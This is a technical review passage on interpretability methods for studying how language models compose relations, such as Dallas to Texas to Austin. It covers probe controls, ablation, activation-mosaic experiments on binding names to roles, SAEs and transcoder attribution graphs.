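Suppose the activations for the Dallas question contain "Texas" but not "Austin", because the model has not yet done the second hop. A researcher trains a probe on them to predict the capital. If t(Texas) is the model's direction for Texas, training can simply set

a(Austin) ≈ t(Texas), a(Columbus) ≈ t(Ohio), …

and so on for all fifty states. The score for Austin is then high whenever the activation contains Texas. The probe reports "Austin", but it learned the table of capitals from its labels, and the model never computed the answer.

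Whether a test exposes this depends on what the researcher leaves out of the training data.

| Left out of training | If the activations contain only the state | If they also contain the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions, but no city or state entirely | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds |
| Some cities, but no state entirely | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds |
| Some states, with one output per capital | Probe fails | Probe fails |
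| Some states, with a probe that predicts a vector for the answer | Probe usually fails | Probe can succeed |
| All questions about capitals, with a vector probe trained on largest cities | Probe reports Houston for Dallas | Probe can report Austin |

Leaving cities out of the probe's training data doesn't show whether the model has computed the capital. A probe trained on Dallas will also work for Houston, because both activations contain Texas. The researcher has to leave out bridge entities such as Texas, but a probe with one output per capital can't predict a capital that was missing from its training labels, so it will fail whether or not the model has computed the answer.

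A probe that predicts a vector avoids this problem. It computes Mh + c, where M is a matrix and c an offset, and the researcher checks which city's output vector is closest to the result. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also predicts an output vector, that of an attribute such as a person's birthplace, from the activation for the person, and finds a linearly readable signal in five language models.

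That result also shows why testing a probe on unseen states is not a perfect test. If a single matrix turns the vector for any state into the vector for its capital, a probe can learn the matrix from forty states and apply it to the other ten. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) defines this property precisely. It holds when a linear classifier applied to a text's activation exactly reproduces the probabilities the model would give if a particular question followed the text. A probe can then predict the model's answer before the question is asked. Finding "Austin" would then mean that the capital is easy to derive from the representation of Texas, but the model might not have computed the second hop yet.

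Changing the second relation is a stricter test. A probe that learned to map Texas to its largest city will output Houston even when the question asks for the capital. It can output Austin only if it uses information that depends on which relation the question asks about.

A probe for a composed relation faces a similar problem. Suppose the activation for "the mother of the father of" is the sum of one direction for the first relation and another for the second. A probe with a label for every pair of relations can add up the matching directions:

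a(father, mother) = u(father) + v(mother)

If a model encodes each relation in a two-step inference along its own direction, a probe trained to identify pairs of relations will score well on every pair in its training data, even though the model has no feature for any pair. To test whether the relations are encoded separately, a researcher can train one probe for the first relation and another for the second, then test both on pairs that never occurred together in training. Success would show that each relation can be read separately. It would not rule out an additional feature for the pair, which would have to appear as a part of the activation that the sum of the two directions doesn't explain.

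Some recent studies do use demanding splits. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compared three ways a model might encode family relations. It trained probes on 125 families and tested them on 125 others, so memorising individual people could not help. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) showed models nonsense words. The models had to respond "left" or "right" under one of two hidden rules, which they could infer only from feedback. A linear decoder identified the current rule with 75% accuracy under familiar conditions but only 59% under conditions left out of its training, where guessing gives 50%. The task involves no stored relations, but the result shows that an ordinary random split can make a representation look more general than it is.

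### Controls for what the probe learns

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every word a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

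They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The larger probe was hardly more accurate, and its accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity and accuracy can also favor different layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

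For the Dallas question, a suitable control would give each state a random capital, perhaps Boston for Texas and Austin for Ohio. If the activations identify the state, a linear probe will learn these false capitals as easily as the true ones. Selectivity will then be close to zero, which means the probe may be doing the second hop itself. The random labels must be assigned by state. If each city had its own random label, the probe would fail the control on new cities, and selectivity would look high.

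High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests. The score depends on which shortcut the control rules out, as the example of randomly labelled cities shows. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, so it looked like the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. They may identify each word, which is all the task requires.

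Other baselines catch different errors:

- With **random labels**, a researcher shuffles the labels among the examples and trains the probe again. This catches scores that come from uneven label frequencies or from luck in a small dataset. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for geographic facts, repeats the shuffle ten times and reports 1 − (probe error / average error with shuffled labels). A probe no better than the shuffled ones scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.
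- An **untrained model** has the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still carry some information about the words of the prompt. If a probe does equally well on them, the original score doesn't show that the model learned anything relevant.
- A **probe on the raw input** skips the model altogether. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used this baseline for models playing games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. It came close to the probe on activations only when the target was roughly the frequency of the opponent's past moves, which a linear probe can compute for itself. For the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, it stayed near chance, so the model must have done some of the work.

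None of these three checks would reveal that the probe itself is mapping Texas to Austin. Neither an untrained model nor the raw words would let a probe link a new city to Texas, so both baselines would fail, while the probe on the trained model would succeed. That comparison would show that the trained model represents which state the city is in, but it could be misread as showing that the model represents the capital too.

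A control therefore has to test for the specific shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates this with probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, so they had learned more than position.

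### Removing what the probe found

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can delete it and let the remaining layers run. If q₁, q₂, … are perpendicular directions of length one that span everything the probe reads, the edited activation is

h′ = h − Σᵢ (qᵢ · h) qᵢ

A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so researchers repeat the deletion until a new probe does no better than chance. They also delete the same number of random directions to check that the damage doesn't come from simply disturbing the activation. The experiment described above, which removed readable words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, was a test of this kind, though it used directions from a lens instead of a trained probe.

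If the model still answers "Austin" after researchers remove every direction that a linear probe can use to detect Texas, it may have gone from "Dallas" to "Austin" without using Texas as an intermediate step. It may also still represent Texas in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or infer Texas again from "Dallas" in a later layer.

Even if deleting a probe's direction changes the model's answer, the probe may have mislabeled that direction. The faulty probe for capitals had learned a direction for Austin, a(Austin), that was close to the model's direction for Texas, t(Texas), so deleting one also deletes the other. The model then gets the Dallas question wrong, and the researcher concludes that it had been using a representation of Austin. Deletion can show that the model doesn't use some information, but it doesn't reveal whether the probe has labeled the information correctly. If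 the model also gets wrong who governs the state containing Dallas, the deleted direction probably stood for Texas.

Replacing information is often more informative than deleting it, because a replacement should produce a specific new answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* does this without training a probe. For example, after fine-tuning had taught a model that a person was now a citizen of Japan, the model mostly failed on questions about that person's country. The experiment took the model's activation for the new entity from a neutral sentence of the form "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the words that describe the bridge entity, here the person's country. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on how the fact had been taught. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The inserted vector comes from a sentence that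 doesn't mention the second relation, so it can't contain a table of final answers learned from a probe's training labels.

### Probing for single relations

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, combined probes with SAE latents to study four relations between words. They took 1,000 pairs for each relation from WordNet, a lexical database, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. Each pair appeared in three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together". For every layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes, so guessing would give about 20% accuracy. No word occurred in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not rely on memorising that "animal" is usually the more general word of a pair.

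The table shows accuracy at the best layer.

| Relation | Example | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 124M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | happy → joyful | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Antonym | happy → sad | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More general word | dog → animal | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| More specific word | dog → beagle | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Unrelated pair | dog → table | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Probe accuracy rises with model size for every class, including the unrelated pairs. Diera and Scherp call these pairs random controls, but they are a fifth class with correct labels, whereas a control task uses random labels. The rise in accuracy on this class from 55% to 93% means that unrelated words are easier to recognise in larger models, not that the probe memorises more. They also write that accuracy on this class stays below accuracy on most of the relations, but in GPT-2 and Llama it is higher than on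 every relation except antonyms. They do not report selectivity as Hewitt and Liang define it.

A probe that has learned the direction of a relation should give the opposite label when the two words are swapped. In a test on Llama, swapping the words reduced accuracy from 88% to 81% for pairs that had originally gone from a word to a more general one, and from 89% to 65% for pairs that had gone to a more specific one. The probe had therefore learned direction only partly. Averaging over all tokens may have contributed, because it discards much of the information about word order.

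Diera and Scherp then tested whether a few SAE latents carry the same signal as the dense activations. They trained a probe on 32,768 latents, ranked them by their weight in the probe, and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 90% of the effect of the top 327. That set contained 256 latents for Llama and 296 for the smaller models, which is under 1% of the dictionary but many more than a single dedicated feature. The count may overstate how widely the signal is spread, since an ordinary linear probe tends to divide its weight among latents that are active together.

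In Llama, setting the selected latents to zero changed the probe's prediction from the correct relation to a wrong one in 62% of examples for antonyms, 41% for more specific words, 35% for more general words and 24% for synonyms. Adding the latents to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe assigned to the intended relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2, the selected latents had little effect.

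These interventions changed the probe's output, but Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's next word. They chose the latents for their weight in that same probe, so some effect was to be expected. The study covers only single relations, so it leaves open whether Llama would represent "the opposite of a more general word" as one relation or two.

### Probing for the middle of a composition

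Several studies have trained probes on tasks that require more than one step. They test for the intermediate value, which can help show how a model reaches its answer, but not for a feature that represents the whole composition.

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) compares two kinds of model on multi-step arithmetic problems. In a model prompted to answer without writing its reasoning, linear probes found the results of the first and last steps but hardly any in between. In a model trained for this kind of reasoning, the intermediate results appeared one after another, and they appeared in later layers when the problem was longer. The second result became readable around layer 20 in three-step problems and around layer 23 in four-step ones. In five-step problems, the model reached its final layer before the results of the last two steps appeared.

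Models that can reuse their layers show a clearer sequence. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies CODI, a model that reasons in a series of internal vectors instead of words. In a two-hop task with 50 possible values, where chance is 2%, a linear probe could easily read the intermediate value throughout these vectors. It mostly could not read the input needed for the second hop until the end, which suggests that the model delays the final step until then.

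*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) examines a model that passes its activations through the same four layers several times, so one copy of a fact can be used at any hop. Separate probes for each pass, layer, hop and position showed that entities further along the chain became readable as processing continued, and that the next entity began to appear while the current one was still present. The study also stops the model early and reads the model's own output layer, which avoids any distortion from a trained probe.

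The most awkward result for probing comes from Johnston and colleagues, whose small transformers answered two-hop questions about invented people. The researchers already had strong evidence about which models composed facts and which memorised answers, because only the composing models could answer unseen combinations. They expected linear probes to find the bridge entity more easily in the composing models. For comparison, they trained probes to predict an arbitrary relation of the first person in the question, such as Bob's boss when the question was about Bob's mother.

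The table gives the lowest loss that a probe with access to all the tested positions reached at any layer. A probe without information would have a loss of 6.47.

| Parameters | Relations per person | Method | Bridge entity | Arbitrary relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 4 | Memorising | 4.64 | 4.89 |
| 0.9 million | 17 | Composing | 5.46 | 5.49 |
| 2.2 million | 17 | Composing | 4.57 | 4.45 |
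| 6.4 million | 17 | Composing | 4.28 | 4.24 |
| 13.6 million | 17 | Composing | 3.67 | 3.76 |

Of the two smallest models, the one that memorised gave the better probe result. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that model's data had only four relations per person and so fewer candidates to choose from. But in the composing models too, the bridge entity was barely easier to predict than a relation irrelevant to the question.

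Results at the person's name show that a probe can succeed without reading a bridge entity. The name comes before the relation in these questions, so at that position the model has no information about whether the question concerns Bob's mother or his boss. A probe there still reached a loss of 3.98 in the largest model. Either the model had already retrieved many facts about Bob, or the probe had learned from its labels who Bob's relatives and colleagues were. In both cases, the probe could narrow down the candidates before the first hop was possible.

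The composing models answered combinations they had never seen, so they must have represented something that linked the two hops. This link may have been spread over several positions or encoded in a way that a linear probe cannot detect.

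## Relations stated in the prompt and how they are combined

A link that spans several positions is easier to study when the prompt states the facts. Suppose the prompt is "Alice's daughter is Beth. Beth's daughter is Carol. Who is Carol's grandmother?" The model can't have stored the answer in its weights, because another prompt may give the same names different relations. It has to build the whole representation as it processes the prompt, and a researcher can change one word to see which activations change. Models also combine stated facts more reliably than facts recalled from their weights, so there are more correct answers to examine.

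### Why a plain sum is not enough

Binding means keeping track of who stands in which relation to whom. A model that represented "Alice has daughter Beth" by adding up one vector per word could not do this, because "Beth has daughter Alice" would give the same sum. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives another example. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector can represent a scene with both animals, but not which one is sitting on the other.

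They survey schemes that would solve the problem. The table shows three of them for an ordered pair (x, y), and what each would mean for a search for features.

| Scheme | Representation of the pair | Directions an SAE might find |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix binding | Ax + By | Two for each concept, one per place in the pair |
| Tensor binding | xyᵀ, compressed to the size of one vector | One for each pair of concepts |
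| Shared identifier | x and y stay at separate tokens, which carry similar ID vectors | Possibly none for the link |

In matrix binding, A and B are fixed matrices that mark the two places in the pair, such as mother and daughter. If they are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, then Av and Bv will be nearly perpendicular for any feature direction v. A later layer can check whether Alice is the mother by computing r · Av, where r is the sum and v is the direction for Alice. Matrix binding puts twice as many directions in the same space, which increases interference. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention does something similar, because each attention head applies its own matrix to the information it copies.

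The tensor xyᵀ contains the product of each number in x with each number in y. Multiplying it by y recovers x up to a scale factor, since (xyᵀ)y = ‖y‖²x. For vectors of 4,000 numbers, the tensor has 16 million entries, so practical versions compress it and recover x only approximately. A related scheme for vectors of zeros and ones shuffles the entries of y and records where the result differs from x. Comparing this record with the shuffled y recovers x. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence on whether trained networks use tensor schemes.

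Tensor binding would make dedicated features harder to identify. It uses one formula to assign a direction to every ordered pair of concepts, including pairs the model has never encountered, and 1,000 concepts form a million such pairs. Finding a direction for one combination would therefore not prove that the model had stored that combination. A researcher would also have to show that rare combinations have no such direction.

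A model can also link two tokens by reference, as computer programs do. One token might carry the position of the other, or the two might carry similar identifiers. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt found signs of such identifiers in language models.

Wattenberg and Viégas warn of two dangers for methods that look for features. One is that a concept may have several vectors, which they call echo features. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector:

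t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content, the model has two directions for toxicity, v for the current word and Av for the previous one. A probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones will learn Av. The probe may predict toxic text well, but deleting Av may have little effect on the output if the model relies mostly on v.

The other danger, which Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter, is that relations may stay hidden. If a model assigns identifiers arbitrarily in each prompt, no direction keeps the same meaning across prompts, so neither an SAE nor a probe has anything consistent to learn. Even when a combination has a direction, it may occur too rarely for an SAE to discover it. Wattenberg and Viégas describe both dangers as conjectures based on idealised settings and call for experiments to test them.

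### Recombining activations from two prompts

Patching, which copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's, can show which scheme a model uses. But the patch also changes the representations of later words in the prompt, because the model computes them partly from the copied activation.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) avoid this side effect in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They record all the model's activations while it reads the stated relations, and treat the activations at one token position, across all layers, as a row. They then combine rows from different prompts into a new set, which they call a mosaic, and hold it fixed while the model processes the question normally. The model itself interprets the mosaic, so there is no probe that could learn the answers from its labels, but the results mean little when the model can't do the task.

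They tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Every prompt stated two relations among three entities. The tasks fall into four families:

| Family | Stated relations | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Family trees | Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol | Is Carol's grandmother Alice? |
| Order | The library is east of the museum; the museum is east of the station | Is the station west of the library? |
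| Signed interactions | Gene axs activates bpy; bpy represses chh | Does axs repress chh? |
| Equivalence | Proposition I is equivalent to II; II is incompatible with III | Is III equivalent to I? |

The prompts contained no solved examples, and the models had to answer in one word without written reasoning. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on associations with familiar names. The researchers ran each experiment 50 times with newly chosen names. The results below are for Gemma 3 27B on family trees unless stated otherwise. The other models and tasks mostly showed similar patterns where the model could do the task.

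### A role that any name can fill

A model could represent "Alice has daughter Beth" by attaching a fact to Beth, such as "her mother is Alice". Language models seem to represent many facts from training this way, as attributes of an entity. A model could instead represent the family's structure without names and then bind each name to a role in it.

To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues combined activations from two prompts. The original prompt was about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the donor prompt described the same relations among Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They replaced the original prompt's activation row for the first "Beth" with the donor prompt's row for the first "Eve". If Eve's row contains the fact "her mother is Daisy", the model should still name Daisy as Eve's mother. If the row contains Eve's name and a role, Eve should take Beth's place in the original family, and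 the model should name Alice as her mother.

The model answered that Eve's mother was Alice and gave almost no extra probability to Daisy. It also answered that Carol was Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter. When asked for Alice's daughter, it divided the probability between Eve and Beth, whose name still occurred at the start of the second sentence.

The answer about Eve's daughter rules out some simpler explanations. If the model stored only an ordered list of words, or two separate mother–daughter pairs linked only by the name Beth, the mosaic would amount to "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", and Carol would be Beth's daughter, not Eve's. The result makes sense if the model represents the middle person as one entity with a mother and a daughter, whatever her name.

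The researchers ran two controls to test whether token positions could serve as the roles. In one, they swapped the rows for Alice and Beth after the model had read the prompt, which also swapped the positions that attention assigns to them. In the other, they inserted spaces before the text to record Alice's row at Beth's usual position, and Beth's row at Alice's. Neither change affected the answers much.

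The model computes the row for the first "Eve" before it reads that she has a daughter, so this row cannot contain her full place in the family. The role it carries is probably a label that later rows use to link Eve to Carol. Both prompts introduced the people in the same order, so the label could mean "second person mentioned". The controls rule out a code for token position but not this kind of label, which would resemble the identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt described.

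### Names and roles add up

Qin and colleagues then tested whether the row for a name n in a role s is a sum of two parts:

a(n, s) ≈ φ(n) + ψ(s)

Here φ(n) depends only on the name and ψ(s) only on the role. If this holds, subtracting the rows for the same name in two roles cancels the name:

δ = a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ ψ(s₂) − ψ(s₁)

To obtain a role-swap vector, δ, the researchers used one prompt in which Daisy was the first of three people and another in which she was the last, then subtracted her row in the first prompt from her row in the second. This vector should work for any name. When they added δ to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged places in the family, although neither had appeared in the prompts used to compute δ.

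This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use a separate, unrelated code for every combination of name and role. The exceptions were all in tasks about order, such as comparisons of age or height. Qin and colleagues suspect that in those tasks the tokens after a name hold copies of its role, and that the model received conflicting information because the edit left those copies unchanged.

### Combined while reading or when the question arrives

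A sum of name and role explains how the model represents one person, but it doesn't explain when the model works out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The model could combine the two relations as it reads them, which Qin and colleagues call prospective composition, or store them separately and combine them only when a question requires it, which they call retrospective composition.

A simple numerical map shows how prospective composition could work. Put Alice at 0, and let "has daughter" mean one step down and "has mother" one step up. The two prompts in the experiment differ only in the first relation:

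| | Original prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First relation | Alice has daughter Beth | Alice has mother Beth |
| Second relation | Beth has daughter Carol | Beth has daughter Carol |
| Beth's place on the map | −1 | +1 |
| Carol's place on the map | −2 | 0 |
| What Carol is to Alice | Granddaughter | Sister |

The researchers kept the first sentence of the original prompt but replaced the rows from the second "has daughter" to "Carol" with those from the donor prompt. The words in this span are identical in both prompts, so their rows can differ only because of the earlier text.

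If the model combines relations at question time, the new rows contain only the step from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts. The model applies that step to Beth, who is still Alice's daughter, and concludes that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If the model combines relations while reading, Carol's row already contains her position, 0, which is level with Alice, and the model should conclude that she is Alice's sister.

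Most answers matched the original prompt, so Carol remained Alice's granddaughter. The same held across the other tasks and models. Qin and colleagues conclude that models mainly store the stated relations as separate links and combine them when the question arrives.

The design leaves some doubt because the full stop after "Carol" kept its original row, and the model had read both relations by that point. If the model combined them there, that row would also favour "granddaughter". Repeating the test with the full stop's row replaced as well would settle this.

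There were also exceptions, most clearly in family trees. When the two prompts were exchanged, so that the original contained "Alice has mother Beth" and the replaced rows came from "Alice has daughter Beth", some of Gemma's answers followed the donor prompt. On the numerical map, this mosaic puts Beth at +1 and Carol at −2, three generations apart instead of one. Gemma did have trouble with whether Beth was Carol's mother, although both prompts stated that she was. But its answer to another question about the same mosaic followed the original prompt, so both kinds of information may be present. Llama 3.1 70B showed an exception even when the prompts were not exchanged.

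Plots of Llama's activations support the same conclusion. The activations depended on both relations at the second relation word, such as "daughter", but mainly on the most recent relation at the final name. In tasks about order, Qin and colleagues also saw some answers shift towards the donor prompt, but these shifts are harder to interpret because the models often fail to answer "Unknown" when the prompt doesn't determine the answer.

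Qin and colleagues do not know why a model uses early combinations for some questions and not others, but they tentatively suggest that some statistical property of the training data is responsible. This would fit the hypothesis about frequent inferences, since "grandmother" and "sister" often appear in text as single relations. However, they did not measure how often any relation occurs. An activation that depends on both relations might also contain only separate information about each one. The direction would count as a dedicated feature for "granddaughter" only if it also appeared when a text uses that word.

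The model could combine the relations at question time and still have a dedicated feature for "grandmother". The question contains that word, and the feature may trigger two lookups of "mother of". The mosaics show when the model combines the relations, but Qin and colleagues did not trace the computation that follows the links.

### From a name to a role and back

They did examine how the model moves from names to the nameless structure and back. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model would have to find Beth's role from her name, then the mother's role, and finally the name in that role. Attention can do the first and last steps. Each token has keys, which determine whether a later token reads from it, and values, which contain what the later token reads. The first step requires names in the keys, and the last requires them in the values.

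Qin and colleagues removed information about names from selected keys and values by replacing them with averages over 100 prompts with different names. The model could still answer when name information remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later layers, but not with the reverse arrangement. This fits the proposed order, from name to role and then from role to name.

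They then removed name information from as many keys and values as possible. The model's performance held until about 200 were left, roughly 1% of the total, spread across many layers. At some stages the discarded keys and values were also enough to support the answers, so this small set is sufficient but not necessary.

Editing the set produced contradictory answers. When the researchers replaced the values for Alice with those for Daisy, the model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. Only the question about the mother requires the model to retrieve Alice's name from her role, so only that answer changed. In some other tasks these edits had unexpected effects, perhaps because the model stored other copies of the same information.

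### Small transformers with a known circuit

It is hard to tell whether an SAE has missed something in a large model, because nobody knows the complete circuit. A small model is a better test, and *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer without MLPs that answers questions about facts in its prompt. *Investigating Relational Composition*, by a project member, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

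Each prompt stated five to eight facts, such as "Alice lives in Paris", in an artificial code, then gave a relation and an entity and asked for the matching value. The model answered every test question correctly. At the end of each fact, one attention head in the first layer writes an address identifying the entity and the relation, and another writes the value, such as "Paris". In the second layer, attention compares the question with all the addresses and copies the value from the fact whose address matches.

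There are 1,000 possible pairs of entity and relation, and the model could have learned an unrelated address for each. Instead, the addresses nearly fit a sum:

address(E, R) ≈ μ + u(E) + v(R)

Here μ is a constant vector, u(E) depends only on the entity and v(R) only on the relation. The formula explains 99.8% of the variation between the average addresses. To confirm that the model uses the addresses, the experimenters copied the correct address to the wrong fact and corrupted the original. The model then gave the value from the wrong fact, and the score difference between the two answers moved from 24.46 in favour of the right one to 24.49 in favour of the wrong one.

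A linear probe identified the entity-relation pair with 100% accuracy, although the model has no separate feature for any pair. A probe can do this by adding the directions for the entity and the relation.

The experimenters also trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, an average of eight of which were active at a time. The SAEs' reconstructions explained over 99% of the variation in the activations. For each entity, relation or pair, the experimenters looked for the latent that identified it best by F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a latent is active in every matching case and in no others. In the output of the address head, the average best score was 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. In the sum of both heads' outputs, it was 0.958 for values but only 0.195 for pairs.

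*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents the missing pairs as a failure of the SAEs, but if each address is the sum of an entity and a relation, an accurate dictionary should have no latent for the pair. The scores for entities and relations are stronger evidence of failure, because the model uses these parts and a perfect dictionary would have a clean latent for each.

In the experiment's 16 million training prompts, each with at least five facts, the average pair occurred at least 80,000 times, and the model still built its address from parts. Frequent repetition is therefore not enough to create a dedicated feature. But the value for a pair changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had no fixed answer to memorise, whereas a fact like the link from Dallas to Austin always has the same answer.

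### Order as a matter of degree

Other small transformers bind without giving each place in a pair its own direction. *Order by Scale* describes an attention-only model that represents an ordered pair as a weighted sum:

r = αx + βy

In a weighted sum, the order depends on which weight is larger. For example, 0.7 duck + 0.3 capybara could mean that the duck comes first, and 0.3 duck + 0.7 capybara could mean that it comes second. A plain sum loses the order only because it gives both vectors the same weight.

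The same two features are active in both cases, so recording only which features are active would not distinguish the pairs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs trained on a model of this type, which copies pairs of tokens in order. In one SAE, the value of a single latent tracked how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling that one latent made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active.

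So an SAE can recover the order of a pair, but the latent encodes that order in how strongly it activates. A search for dedicated features that only checks whether a latent is on or off could miss a relation that a single latent encodes. Both experiments used deliberately simple models, and it is not yet known whether language models represent order this way.

### Distributed does not mean unstructured

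Under the hypothesis, several features jointly represent a new combination, and the results with large models support this. For example, if Alice belongs to a family only within one prompt, the model has no single feature for her place in it. The representation combines a part for her name with a part for her role, and her link to Carol also depends on activations at other tokens.

But such a representation is made of reusable parts that combine by a fixed rule, which is why the role-swap vector obtained from Daisy also worked on Alice. If the representation only made sense as a whole, the change from one role to another would be different for every name. In Olah's terms, the content is divided into parts, whether or not each part also extends over many neurons. A researcher who finds no single latent for a relation therefore still has to look for the parts and the rule that combines them.

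These experiments used new names but familiar relations. "Mother of" followed by "mother of" is a common combination, even when it connects three random strings. The results therefore show that a model can apply known relations to new entities, but they are much weaker evidence about new combinations of relations. Researchers could use the same mosaics to compare pairs of relations that are common in text with pairs that are rare, while keeping the individual relations equally familiar. If models learn to combine common pairs while reading, answers should follow the donor prompt more often for common pairs than for rare ones.

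## Single features, groups of features and the paths between them

Mosaics can show when a model combines two relations, but they copy whole activations, so they cannot show which features do the combining. Researchers look for those features by splitting activations into latents and tracing how some latents activate others. If the model has a dedicated feature for the step from Dallas to Austin, that feature should appear in the trace as its own latent.

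### Replacing the MLPs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the next ones. An MLP between two SAEs may have thousands of neurons, each applying a non-linear function, so the effect of one latent on a later one depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem because it predicts the MLP's output directly from a few latents. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace computations this way.

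Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version and trained it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a smaller research model with 18 layers. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(Wₑ(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

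Here x(ℓ) is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the strengths of that layer's latents, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. Wₑ is the encoder and W(k→ℓ) the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training lowers

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where y(ℓ) is the MLP's real output, dᵢ combines all the decoder vectors of latent i, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. The L1 penalty of the basic SAE keeps growing as a latent becomes more active. The tanh function levels off at 1, so this penalty comes closer to counting the active latents.

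The largest transcoder for Claude had 30 million latents, of which an average of 235 were active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the model still chose the same next token for half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions.

### Building, pruning and grouping a graph

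To study a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for that prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The corrected version then reproduces the model's output exactly. The input to each latent also becomes a plain sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier latents:

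A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

h(t) = Σₛ A(s→t)

A(s→t) is the contribution of source s to latent t, a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is the sum over all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. Latent t becomes active if the total contribution to it, h(t), exceeds its threshold. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the latents, tokens, errors and possible outputs.

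With invented numbers, the inputs to a latent that promotes the word "Austin" might look like this:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas, directly | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The total is 3.6. If the threshold is 3, the latent would still activate without the direct contribution from Dallas, but not without the one from Texas.

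Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each contribution and rescale the contributions to each node so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix N gives the influence of each node on the next, N² gives the influence through one intermediate node, and so on. The total influence along all paths is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

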